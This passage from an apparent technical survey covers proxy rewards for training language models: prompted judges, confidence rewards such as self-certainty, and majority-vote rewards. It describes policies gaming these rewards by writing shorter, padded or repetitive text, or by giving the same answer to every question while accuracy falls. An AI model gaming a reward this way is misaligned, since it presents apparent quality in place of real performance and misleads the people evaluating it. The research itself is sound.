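Position bias is the easiest to measure and correct. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, PaLM 2 S in 21% and PaLM 2 XS in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the answer shown first, while the two smaller models nearly always favoured the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels much of the bias but requires twice as many judge calls. Rating answers one at a time avoids position bias altogether.

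Length bias is harder to remove. It added about 8 points to the GPT-4 win rate of Zhao and colleagues' Llama policy. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave its highest rating to very long answers that people disliked. People can also favour length, and a judge that agreed perfectly with such raters would have the same bias. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the policy trained on AI labels wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the SFT baseline's, and adjusting for length reduced its win rate with human raters from 71% to 59%.

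The evidence on style is more limited. Lee, Moon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system that passed a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger model worked less well on pairs of answers designed to mislead by style. But when they added opinions, appeals to authority and assurances of safety to harmful responses, the judge Jev's verdict rarely changed.

### The cost of a judge at every step

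Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But a reward model needs those labels only once, while a prompted judge has to score every answer during training. The price of this scoring depends mostly on the judge. Scoring the 76,800 answers in one of the Jev runs cost between $1.60 and $2.20, or 2 to 3 cents per thousand.

A large commercial model can be much slower. *Silence the Judge* (2026), which proposes a reward that needs no outside judge, reports that GPT-4o was limited to two queries per second and took one to two minutes per call. Training with GPT-4o as the judge took about twice as long as training with the paper's own reward. At two queries per second, scoring 76,800 answers would take almost 11 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model at the speed Chang and colleagues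 measured.

Running a reasoning judge locally avoids the query limit but requires a lot of hardware. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used roughly 3,800 GPU-hours.

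## The model's confidence in its own output

A confidence reward takes almost no extra compute, because the policy already computes a probability for every possible next token as it generates an answer. A prompted judge, by contrast, has to process every answer. A confidence reward also needs no reference answer or second model. In early experiments, small models trained on their own confidence improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained with the correct answers. The gains rarely last beyond a few dozen training steps. After that, confidence keeps rising while accuracy falls, in some runs to zero.

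Most of these studies compare confidence with a checker that has the correct answers, not with a reward model trained on preferences, so they are good evidence on whether confidence tracks correctness but weak evidence on whether it tracks what people prefer.

### Four measures of confidence

The policy generates an answer of T tokens. At each position t, it assigns a probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary and outputs one of them, y(t).

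| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over positions of −log V − (1/V) × [sum of log p(v) over all tokens v] |
| Token entropy | average over positions of [sum of p(v) × log p(v) over all tokens v] |
| Average log-likelihood | [log p(y(1)) + … + log p(y(T))] / T |
| Sequence probability | p(y(1)) × … × p(y(T)) |

Self-certainty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the policy's distribution, so it is zero when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty, so the token-entropy reward is its negative. Some papers call average log-likelihood "trajectory-level entropy".

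Some of these formulas also appear in the chapter on known answers, where the policy has to predict a fixed reference. Here the policy scores text it wrote itself, so it can raise the reward by writing something easier to predict.

A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to show how the rewards behave:

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Log-likelihood of likeliest token | Probability of likeliest token |
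|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

All four rewards rise as the distribution becomes more peaked. Self-certainty and token entropy measure this directly. The other two depend on which token the policy samples, but on average they are also higher when the distribution is more peaked. The expected log-likelihood of a sampled token is the negative of the entropy. Its expected probability is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.25 for the flat distribution and 0.94 for the sharpest one.

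Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that, under simplifying assumptions about how the policy learns, training on any of the first three rewards lowers its entropy. In their model, the change in entropy after one step is roughly the negative of the covariance between the outputs' log-probabilities and the changes in their scores. A confidence reward raises the scores of outputs that are already likely, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

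The formulas do not depend on whether an answer is correct, so the method works only to the extent that the policy is more confident when it is right.

### Intuitor's results in mathematics and code

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the reward in GRPO with self-certainty, which earlier work had found useful for picking the best of many sampled answers. They called the method Intuitor and used it to train two Qwen2.5 base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives percentages for the 3-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict what a given program will output.

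| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| GRPO, correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 6.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 7.1 |

On mathematics, Intuitor came within 2 to 4 points of a policy trained with correct answers. On code, which neither policy had trained on, Intuitor did clearly better. Zhao and colleagues credit this to rewarding the whole answer instead of only the final result.

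Other results from the same study suggest that much of the gain had little to do with subject knowledge. A version trained on programming problems scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the version trained on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because it mostly wrote repetitive nonsense. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1% without showing it any correct answers. The model must already have had most of the necessary ability, and training made it answer coherently.

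### Rising for 20 steps, then falling

Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty, token entropy and average log-likelihood on more models, also training on MATH, and measured accuracy every 20 steps. These are the MATH500 percentages for self-certainty:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
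| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

Four of the five models ended below where they started, and only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Whether a model falls below its starting point depends on the reward and the test, although the paper's abstract describes the fall as general. Qwen2.5-3B trained with self-certainty was slightly above its starting point on GSM8K after 80 steps. Qwen3-4B trained with token entropy rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500 by step 60 and was still at 78.8% at step 80. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the same run rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%. With Qwen2.5-3B, training broke down within 40 steps under both token entropy and average log-likelihood.

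The difference between MATH500 and AIME probably comes partly from length limits. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes reached the right answer and then kept generating doubts about it until it ran out of tokens, so shorter reasoning could improve its MATH500 score without making it better at mathematics.

For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers separately from correctly formatted ones:

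| MATH500 answers | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Correct, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All correct answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The score improved during the first 20 steps because the model started putting its answers in the required box, not because it solved more problems. By step 40, it was solving 30 fewer. The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers, but the breakdown adds up to 261.

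Zhang and colleagues trace the later losses to a decline in words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The model is usually uncertain when it produces these words, so a confidence reward discourages them. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps of self-certainty training.

Training on token entropy first helped and then hurt in one example, which asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but then used the rest of its tokens going back and forth over whether to write it as 3 − 13x. After 40 steps of training, the model solved the problem and stopped. After 80 steps, it used a quicker method but added 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 incorrectly, getting −5 instead of −13, and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

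### Mixing base and instruction-tuned weights

Instruction-tuned models already follow the required format, which leaves a confidence reward less to improve. They also tend to start with lower entropy. Zhang and colleagues tested the role of entropy by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

merged weights = r × instruction-tuned weights + (1 − r) × base weights

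They then trained each mixture on self-certainty.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights (r) | Initial entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.812 | Improved |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Improved |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Improved |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Improved |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The results fit the theory that confidence rewards help only when a model starts out uncertain. But merging also changes how well the model follows instructions, so either low entropy or good formatting could explain the missing gains. The apparent threshold between 0.44 and 0.49 comes from one family of mixtures and may not apply to other models.

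Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen2.5-Math exception to the model's extensive training on mathematics, which lets it reason well even when it rarely reconsiders. Formatting probably contributed too, since the model started at only 26.5% on GSM8K, compared with 53.2% on the much harder MATH500, and self-certainty training raised its GSM8K score to 77.9%. The exception may also be temporary. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, its accuracy rose and then declined, as did that of the two other models they tried.

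### How each formula fails

He, Zuo and colleagues compared five rewards under the same conditions in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). Four are defined above, and the fifth, the majority-vote reward, is the subject of the next chapter. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuned the settings for each reward separately. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the policy worse, but the rewards failed in different ways.

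Using sequence probability as the reward led to very short answers. Every token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so the policy can get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning than by reasoning well. For example, a wrong answer of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.80, gets a reward of 0.107, while a correct answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, gets only 0.006.

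Token entropy and average log-likelihood divide by length, which removes this penalty but lets the policy raise its reward by padding. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −0.50. If the policy then repeats itself for 300 tokens, each with a log-likelihood of −0.02 because the text is predictable, the average improves to −0.14. Repetition lowers average entropy in the same way, and training on either reward produced repetitive text.

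Self-certainty declined more slowly and kept higher accuracy through one pass over the data. He and colleagues attribute this to the comparison with a uniform distribution at every position, which puts less direct pressure on the probability of the chosen text. The token that the policy writes is only one of V equally weighted terms in the formula, where V is the vocabulary size. If V is 100,000, most of the score depends on how improbable the model makes tokens it would never use. The reward is therefore only loosely tied to how predictable the text is, which would slow the drift but not prevent it, because repetition also makes the distribution more peaked.

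He and colleagues also tested whether rewarding the model's confidence corrects its mistakes. They trained it separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 rounds, with average log-likelihood as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it had favoured at the start, whether right or wrong. The next chapter explains this sharpening for majority voting, and a later one uses the timing of the collapse to predict how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning.

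A further test helps explain how accuracy can still improve. The researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which its most confident answer was usually wrong. The model came to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. It can't have learned their solutions from the training problems, so the improvement must have come from a general change in behaviour, such as a stronger preference for answers it already considered likely.

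### Confident programs that fail their tests

Code seems a natural use for confidence rewards, because complete test suites take a lot of work to build and two correct programs may look different, which makes voting difficult. Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. As rewards, they tried self-certainty, token entropy, average log-likelihood, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The comparison run used GRPO with real test cases.

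The early results were again competitive. Token entropy peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30 and average log-likelihood at 15.1% at step 50, while GRPO with tests reached 15.4% at step 100. All four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Measurements at step 100 show what had changed:

| | Early in training | Four confidence rewards | GRPO with tests |
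|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

He and colleagues had suggested that dividing by length would probably stop answers from becoming too short. In the code study, all four rewards divided by length, and answers still shrank to between a seventh and a tenth of their original length. Dividing by length doesn't prevent this because a policy can raise an average by deleting uncertain text as well as by adding predictable text, and long reasoning contains a lot of uncertain text. Jin and colleagues started with a model that wrote thousands of tokens per answer, so it had a lot to delete.

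Confidence also became less informative as it rose. By step 105, training on self-certainty had raised the confidence scores of both correct and incorrect programs, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than they did after training with tests. Self-certainty had been moderately useful for choosing among the original model's answers, but training on it therefore made it less useful for that purpose.

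Jin and colleagues then tested whether a confidence reward could serve as a warm-up. They trained models on self-certainty, then switched to GRPO with real tests for 40 more steps. Switching after step 50 of self-certainty training gave 15.1% accuracy, about the same as GRPO from scratch, while switching after step 105 gave only 12.0%. A short warm-up might therefore save some test cases, but it didn't improve the final model, and a long one did harm that 40 steps of GRPO could not repair. Models trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% from step 105.

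### Requiring broader confidence

Lu and colleagues give the most extreme example of the gap between confidence and accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. One late answer listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 several times but left out 142, even though the model had already calculated 284/2 = 142. That answer had higher self-certainty than the one from the best version of the model.

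The average can hide a few very uncertain tokens among many trivial ones, so Lu and colleagues replaced it with a vote:

1. They sort the tokens in each answer from most to least certain and average them in ten windows along that ranking.
2. An answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise.

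Answers shorter than 550 tokens don't take part, which removes the reward for extreme brevity. The method also skips any group in which all rewards are equal. The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Start | Intuitor, best version | Voting, final version | GRPO with correct answers, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
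| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

Choosing the best version of a model requires held-out problems with known answers, so comparing Intuitor's best version with the voting method's final version favors Intuitor. A model trained with a simpler reward, which gave 1 to the two most confident answers in each group and 0 to the rest, peaked at 75.9% on the held-out problems but ended at 6.1%, so turning confidence into zeros and ones doesn't by itself prevent collapse.

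Voting on confidence surprisingly beat training with correct answers on both Qwen models, but the comparison run may have been weak. GRPO with correct answers brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 67.8% on MATH500, while Zhang and colleagues had reached 70.0% with the same model using only token entropy, though with different test settings. The voting method may also delay the decline instead of preventing it. Between the middle and end of training, its accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% to 71.1%, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%.

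### Predictable prose

For writing, the most probable text is often the blandest. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, show in one step why a likelihood reward favours it. Suppose a fixed model scores each token by its log-likelihood, and the policy chooses token v with probability q(v). The expected reward is

q(1) × log p(1) + q(2) × log p(2) + … + q(V) × log p(V)

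This is a weighted average of the log-likelihoods, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the policy maximizes it by always choosing the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that samples them in those proportions has an expected reward of −1.03, and a policy that always chooses the first gets −0.69. A KL penalty can stop the policy from collapsing to a single choice, but the reward itself always pushes towards less variety.

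The correction needs two versions of the same model, a general one and a specialist, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the general one on good writing. The corrected reward for a token is

log p(specialist) + k × (1 − p(specialist))^λ × log[p(specialist) / p(general)]

The last factor is large for words that fine-tuning made more likely, so it rewards what is distinctive about good writing. The factor before it shrinks towards zero for words to which the specialist gives a probability close to 1. With k and λ both set to 1 for illustration, a word to which both models give a probability of 0.90 gets a reward of −0.11. For a word with a probability of 0.20 under the specialist and 0.02 under the general model, the correction raises the reward from −1.61, the plain log-likelihood, to 0.23, which is higher than the first word's reward.

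The policy was trained with GRPO on the average reward per token. Each group also included a reference answer, which raises the average that the policy's own answers have to beat. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the last column averaging all nine writing scores in the study:

| Training | Long-form writing | Open-ended questions | Literature and arts | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
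| None (starting model) | 74.7 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| SFT | 83.1 | 73.7 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SFT, then plain log-likelihood | 84.5 | 79.0 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| SFT, then corrected reward | 86.3 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 75.9 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement. The plain reward still helped, even though it favors predictable text, and the correction added 1.6 points on average. With DeepWriter-8B, a model already trained for writing, the plain reward lowered the literature score from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected one raised it to 74.2. The correction also helped on mathematics, where a Qwen model averaged 44.1 after SFT, 48.9 with the plain reward and 50.2 with the corrected one.

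Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged the writing, so the scores may reflect the biases of prompted judges. The evaluation didn't include a comparison with a trained reward model or any human readers. The method also relies on more outside help than Intuitor, because it needs a collection of good writing for the fine-tuning and the references.

### Whether a pretrained model contains a reward model

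Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger theoretical claim for confidence in *Generalist Reward Models*, arguing that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They treat pretraining as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and call the inferred reward the endogenous reward. They prove that reinforcement learning with this reward gives a policy with a better error bound than the original model. In their experiments, the endogenous reward beat prompted judges and sometimes trained reward models.

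To compute the reward, they start from the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Let f(t) be the logit of the token at position t, and let L(t) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. The token's log-probability is f(t) − L(t), and its endogenous reward is

f(t) − L(t + 1) = log p(t) + L(t) − L(t + 1)

Summing the rewards over a whole answer cancels every L except the first, because the value after the end of the answer is zero. The total is the answer's log-probability plus L(1). L(1) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in GRPO. The endogenous reward therefore ranks whole answers to the same prompt exactly as sequence probability does, and it equally favors short, predictable text.

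The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Under that assumption, a likely answer would usually be a good one. The assumption rarely holds for pretraining data, because text from the web also contains common mistakes and clichés, and a model learns to assign those a high probability too. It is more plausible for a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen answers, like Wang and colleagues' specialist.

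A finding that seems to contradict Li and colleagues concerns a different kind of model. Razin, Lin and colleagues, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), studied language models trained on human preferences, which are not training-free proxies. Such an implicit reward model has no extra layer to output a score and uses the language model's own probabilities instead:

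reward = β × log[p(answer, trained model) / p(answer, starting model)]

The researchers trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models on the same preference data. The implicit models were usually less accurate on new answers from the same source and on paraphrased or translated ones. They did about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of model.

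Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models rely more on the exact tokens in an answer. Making one answer more probable may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. They ruled out the alternative explanation that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. In a test on finding a route that visits every point in a network once, implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one.

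Raw likelihood also scores exact tokens, so it probably shares this weakness, though the study didn't test it. Wang and colleagues' correction uses the same ratio of probabilities, but with fine-tuning on good writing instead of preference training. When they removed the plain log-likelihood and trained on only the correction, the long-form writing score fell from 86.3 to 76.2, below the 83.1 from SFT alone.

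## Agreement among the model's own answers

A policy can raise a confidence reward by writing predictable text, because that reward scores every token, but a majority-vote reward depends only on final answers. The policy attempts the same problem many times, and each attempt that reaches the most common answer earns a reward. For hundreds of training steps, small models trained on these votes have performed about as well as models trained on the correct answers. In longer runs on large collections of problems, the vote reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls, and some policies eventually give the same answer to every question.

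### Turning votes into rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). The policy generates 64 solutions to a problem. A program extracts their final answers, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each solution that reaches it and 0 to the rest. To save compute, GRPO then trains on only 32 of the 64.

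Suppose there are eight solutions, of which five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The vote makes 12 the label. If 12 is right, the advantages are exactly those a checker would produce. If the right answer is 15, they are badly wrong:

| Final answer | Solutions | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

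Once all the solutions to a problem agree, that problem gives GRPO no further training signal, so a wrong consensus remains unless training on other problems happens to change it.

Voting requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. That's easy for numbers, but He et al. point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule. For example, 64 essays will almost never match. The studies in this chapter, like most of the confidence studies, therefore compare the proxy with a checker, not with a trained reward model.

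### Early gains in mathematics

Zuo and colleagues trained models directly on the problems of each benchmark, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form. The table shows percentages before and after training for five of their models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
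| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% is about eight more solved problems. Some of the largest gains probably come from formatting. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on confidence appears in the previous chapter, measured 53.2% on MATH-500 for the same untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that starts here at 32.7%. The gains on GPQA were small. The two mathematics models started close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a vote among near-random guesses contains little information.

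When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC problems using its own majority votes as labels, the accuracy of both its single answers and its 16-answer votes rose. The labels therefore improved during training, and the model learned more than to repeat its original majority answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

A stricter test keeps the training and test problems apart. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three problem collections and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Training with voted answers matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers on about 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 older AIME problems. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 competition problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved with true answers. At its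 peak, training with voted answers roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy for all three training collections. But on DAPO, its accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell, while accuracy with true answers kept improving.

### How voting amplifies the majority

He and colleagues worked out what the vote does to a single problem. In each round, training seeks a new policy that maximises

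average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ current policy)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty, written λ in the first chapter. This problem has a known exact solution. The new probability of each solution is its current probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else, so only solutions that reach the majority answer get the extra factor. If p is the majority answer's current share of the probability, its odds after an optimal update are

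new odds = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct. With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a share of 0.40 and the correct answer is close behind with 0.35:

| Optimal updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
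| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

After four updates, a batch of 32 solutions has only about a 40% chance of containing the correct answer, so even a good verifier introduced then would often have no correct answer to find.

The penalty doesn't stop this process because each round measures KL divergence from the current policy, which has already moved. If every round measured it from the starting model, the share in this example would stop at 0.64. Measuring from the starting model wouldn't help much with the weak penalties common in practice. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000.

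He et al. proved that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and each update increases its share by a meaningful amount. The remaining gap to 1 shrinks by a factor approaching e^(−1/β) per round, but only if every update reaches its optimum. Real updates stop short of the optimum, so convergence takes longer.

The assumptions were tested on four MATH problems, with 1,024 solutions drawn for each problem at every step. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer solutions, which makes the first assumption less reliable. If two answers have shares of 55% and 45%, the second wins a vote among eight solutions 39% of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) therefore treats vote training as a partly random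 race between the leading answers.

### Rising votes and falling accuracy

To see the effect over a whole dataset, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, once with votes and once with true answers. Early in training, the policy trained on votes matched or beat the policy trained on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, its vote reward kept rising while its accuracy on all three fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the policy collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

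A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards, which partly explains the early success. Suppose 16 solutions include three that share a wrong answer, one that is correct, and 12 with scattered wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong label, but it correctly gives 0 to the 12 scattered answers, so 75% of the rewards are right. The same mistake becomes more harmful as agreement grows: if training raises the wrong majority to 12 solutions, with one still correct and three scattered, only 19% of the rewards are right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), discussed in the next chapter, examines how errors from different problems combine.

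Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that the wrong votes cause the decline. They trained Qwen3 models with all the votes, with true answers, and with only the correct votes. Training with all the votes improved the models and then made them rapidly worse, and vote accuracy was already falling before the sharp drop. Performance stayed stable when the wrong votes were removed. This comparison separates the effect of wrong labels from other possible causes, but removing wrong votes isn't a practical remedy because identifying them requires the true answers.

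In the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, the collapsed policy wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. The KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall, so it would have been a useful warning here, unlike in the legal-reasoning run described in the first chapter.

The clearest example comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, in which Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. One problem asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. Another problem asked for the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction, and the model derived the right formula but again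 answered 0. All its other attempts at both problems also ended in 0, so the vote reward was 1.0 each time.

A person reading only the reasoning would have thought this policy was doing well. The sharpening theorem doesn't predict its behaviour. If the policy had settled on its most common answer to each problem, it would probably have answered 68.4 to the sucrose problem. Something must have pulled the answers to different problems towards the same value.

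### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. conclude that settings determine when a policy collapses, not whether it does. Their tuning experiments support this for one base model on one large dataset, but other experiments in the same paper found exceptions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, each for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The 32-problem and 512-problem results held when the runs were repeated with three random seeds.

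The starting model also mattered. On the full dataset, almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were correct by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, more than 80% of rewards were correct throughout the run.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation for the effect of dataset size. In this simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus, and half the problems lean each way. The leaning depends on one parameter that belongs to the problem and another that all the problems share. The shared parameter stands for anything that moves all of a network's answers together, such as a bias towards a particular number. With three solutions per vote, training pushes a problem towards plus with an average force of

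F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. A negative F is a push towards minus. The force towards plus is greatest, at about 0.096, when p is 79%.

Suppose a chance run of votes shifts the shared parameter towards plus. Problems that lean towards plus become more certain, and problems that lean towards minus become less certain. While all of them are below 79% certainty, the force increases with certainty, so the plus side now pulls harder than the minus side and the shift grows. Above 79%, the force decreases with certainty, so the shift dies away.

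The result depends on how long the problems stay below 79%. A problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, so each problem becomes certain more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter changes with every problem, so a larger dataset gives the bias more time to grow. Collapse is likely when

c² × N × log(0.096 / initial force) > 2.6

where c is the strength of the shared influence. With c = 0.1, the formula compares with the simulations as follows:

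| Initial probability of the preferred answer | Critical number of problems, formula | Critical number, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 160 | 189 |
| 62% | 510 | 536 |
| 75% | 10,100 | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | No collapse | No collapse |

The chance of collapse rose sharply from 0 to 1 as the number of problems increased three- or fourfold. In runs that collapsed, the vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance with two answers. Ding fitted the constant 2.6 to the simulations, so they test only whether a single value works for all of them. A single value worked fairly well, since the constant stayed between 2.1 and 3.6 across 12 combinations of shared influence and initial confidence. When all the problems started above 79%, none changed its answer, even in runs ten times as long.

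The theory was less accurate on a real network. Ding trained a small Transformer to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. As predicted, collapse was more common with more problems and with less confident starting models. A version of the network built without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back restored the collapse. But one confident network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The best predictor was right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time.

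Ding tested no pretrained language model, so the claim that confident models never collapse holds only for the simplified model. The evidence that dataset size matters is stronger, because He and colleagues observed the effect directly. Their threshold, between 128 and 512 problems, applies to one model with one set of training settings, and the threshold for another model could be very different.

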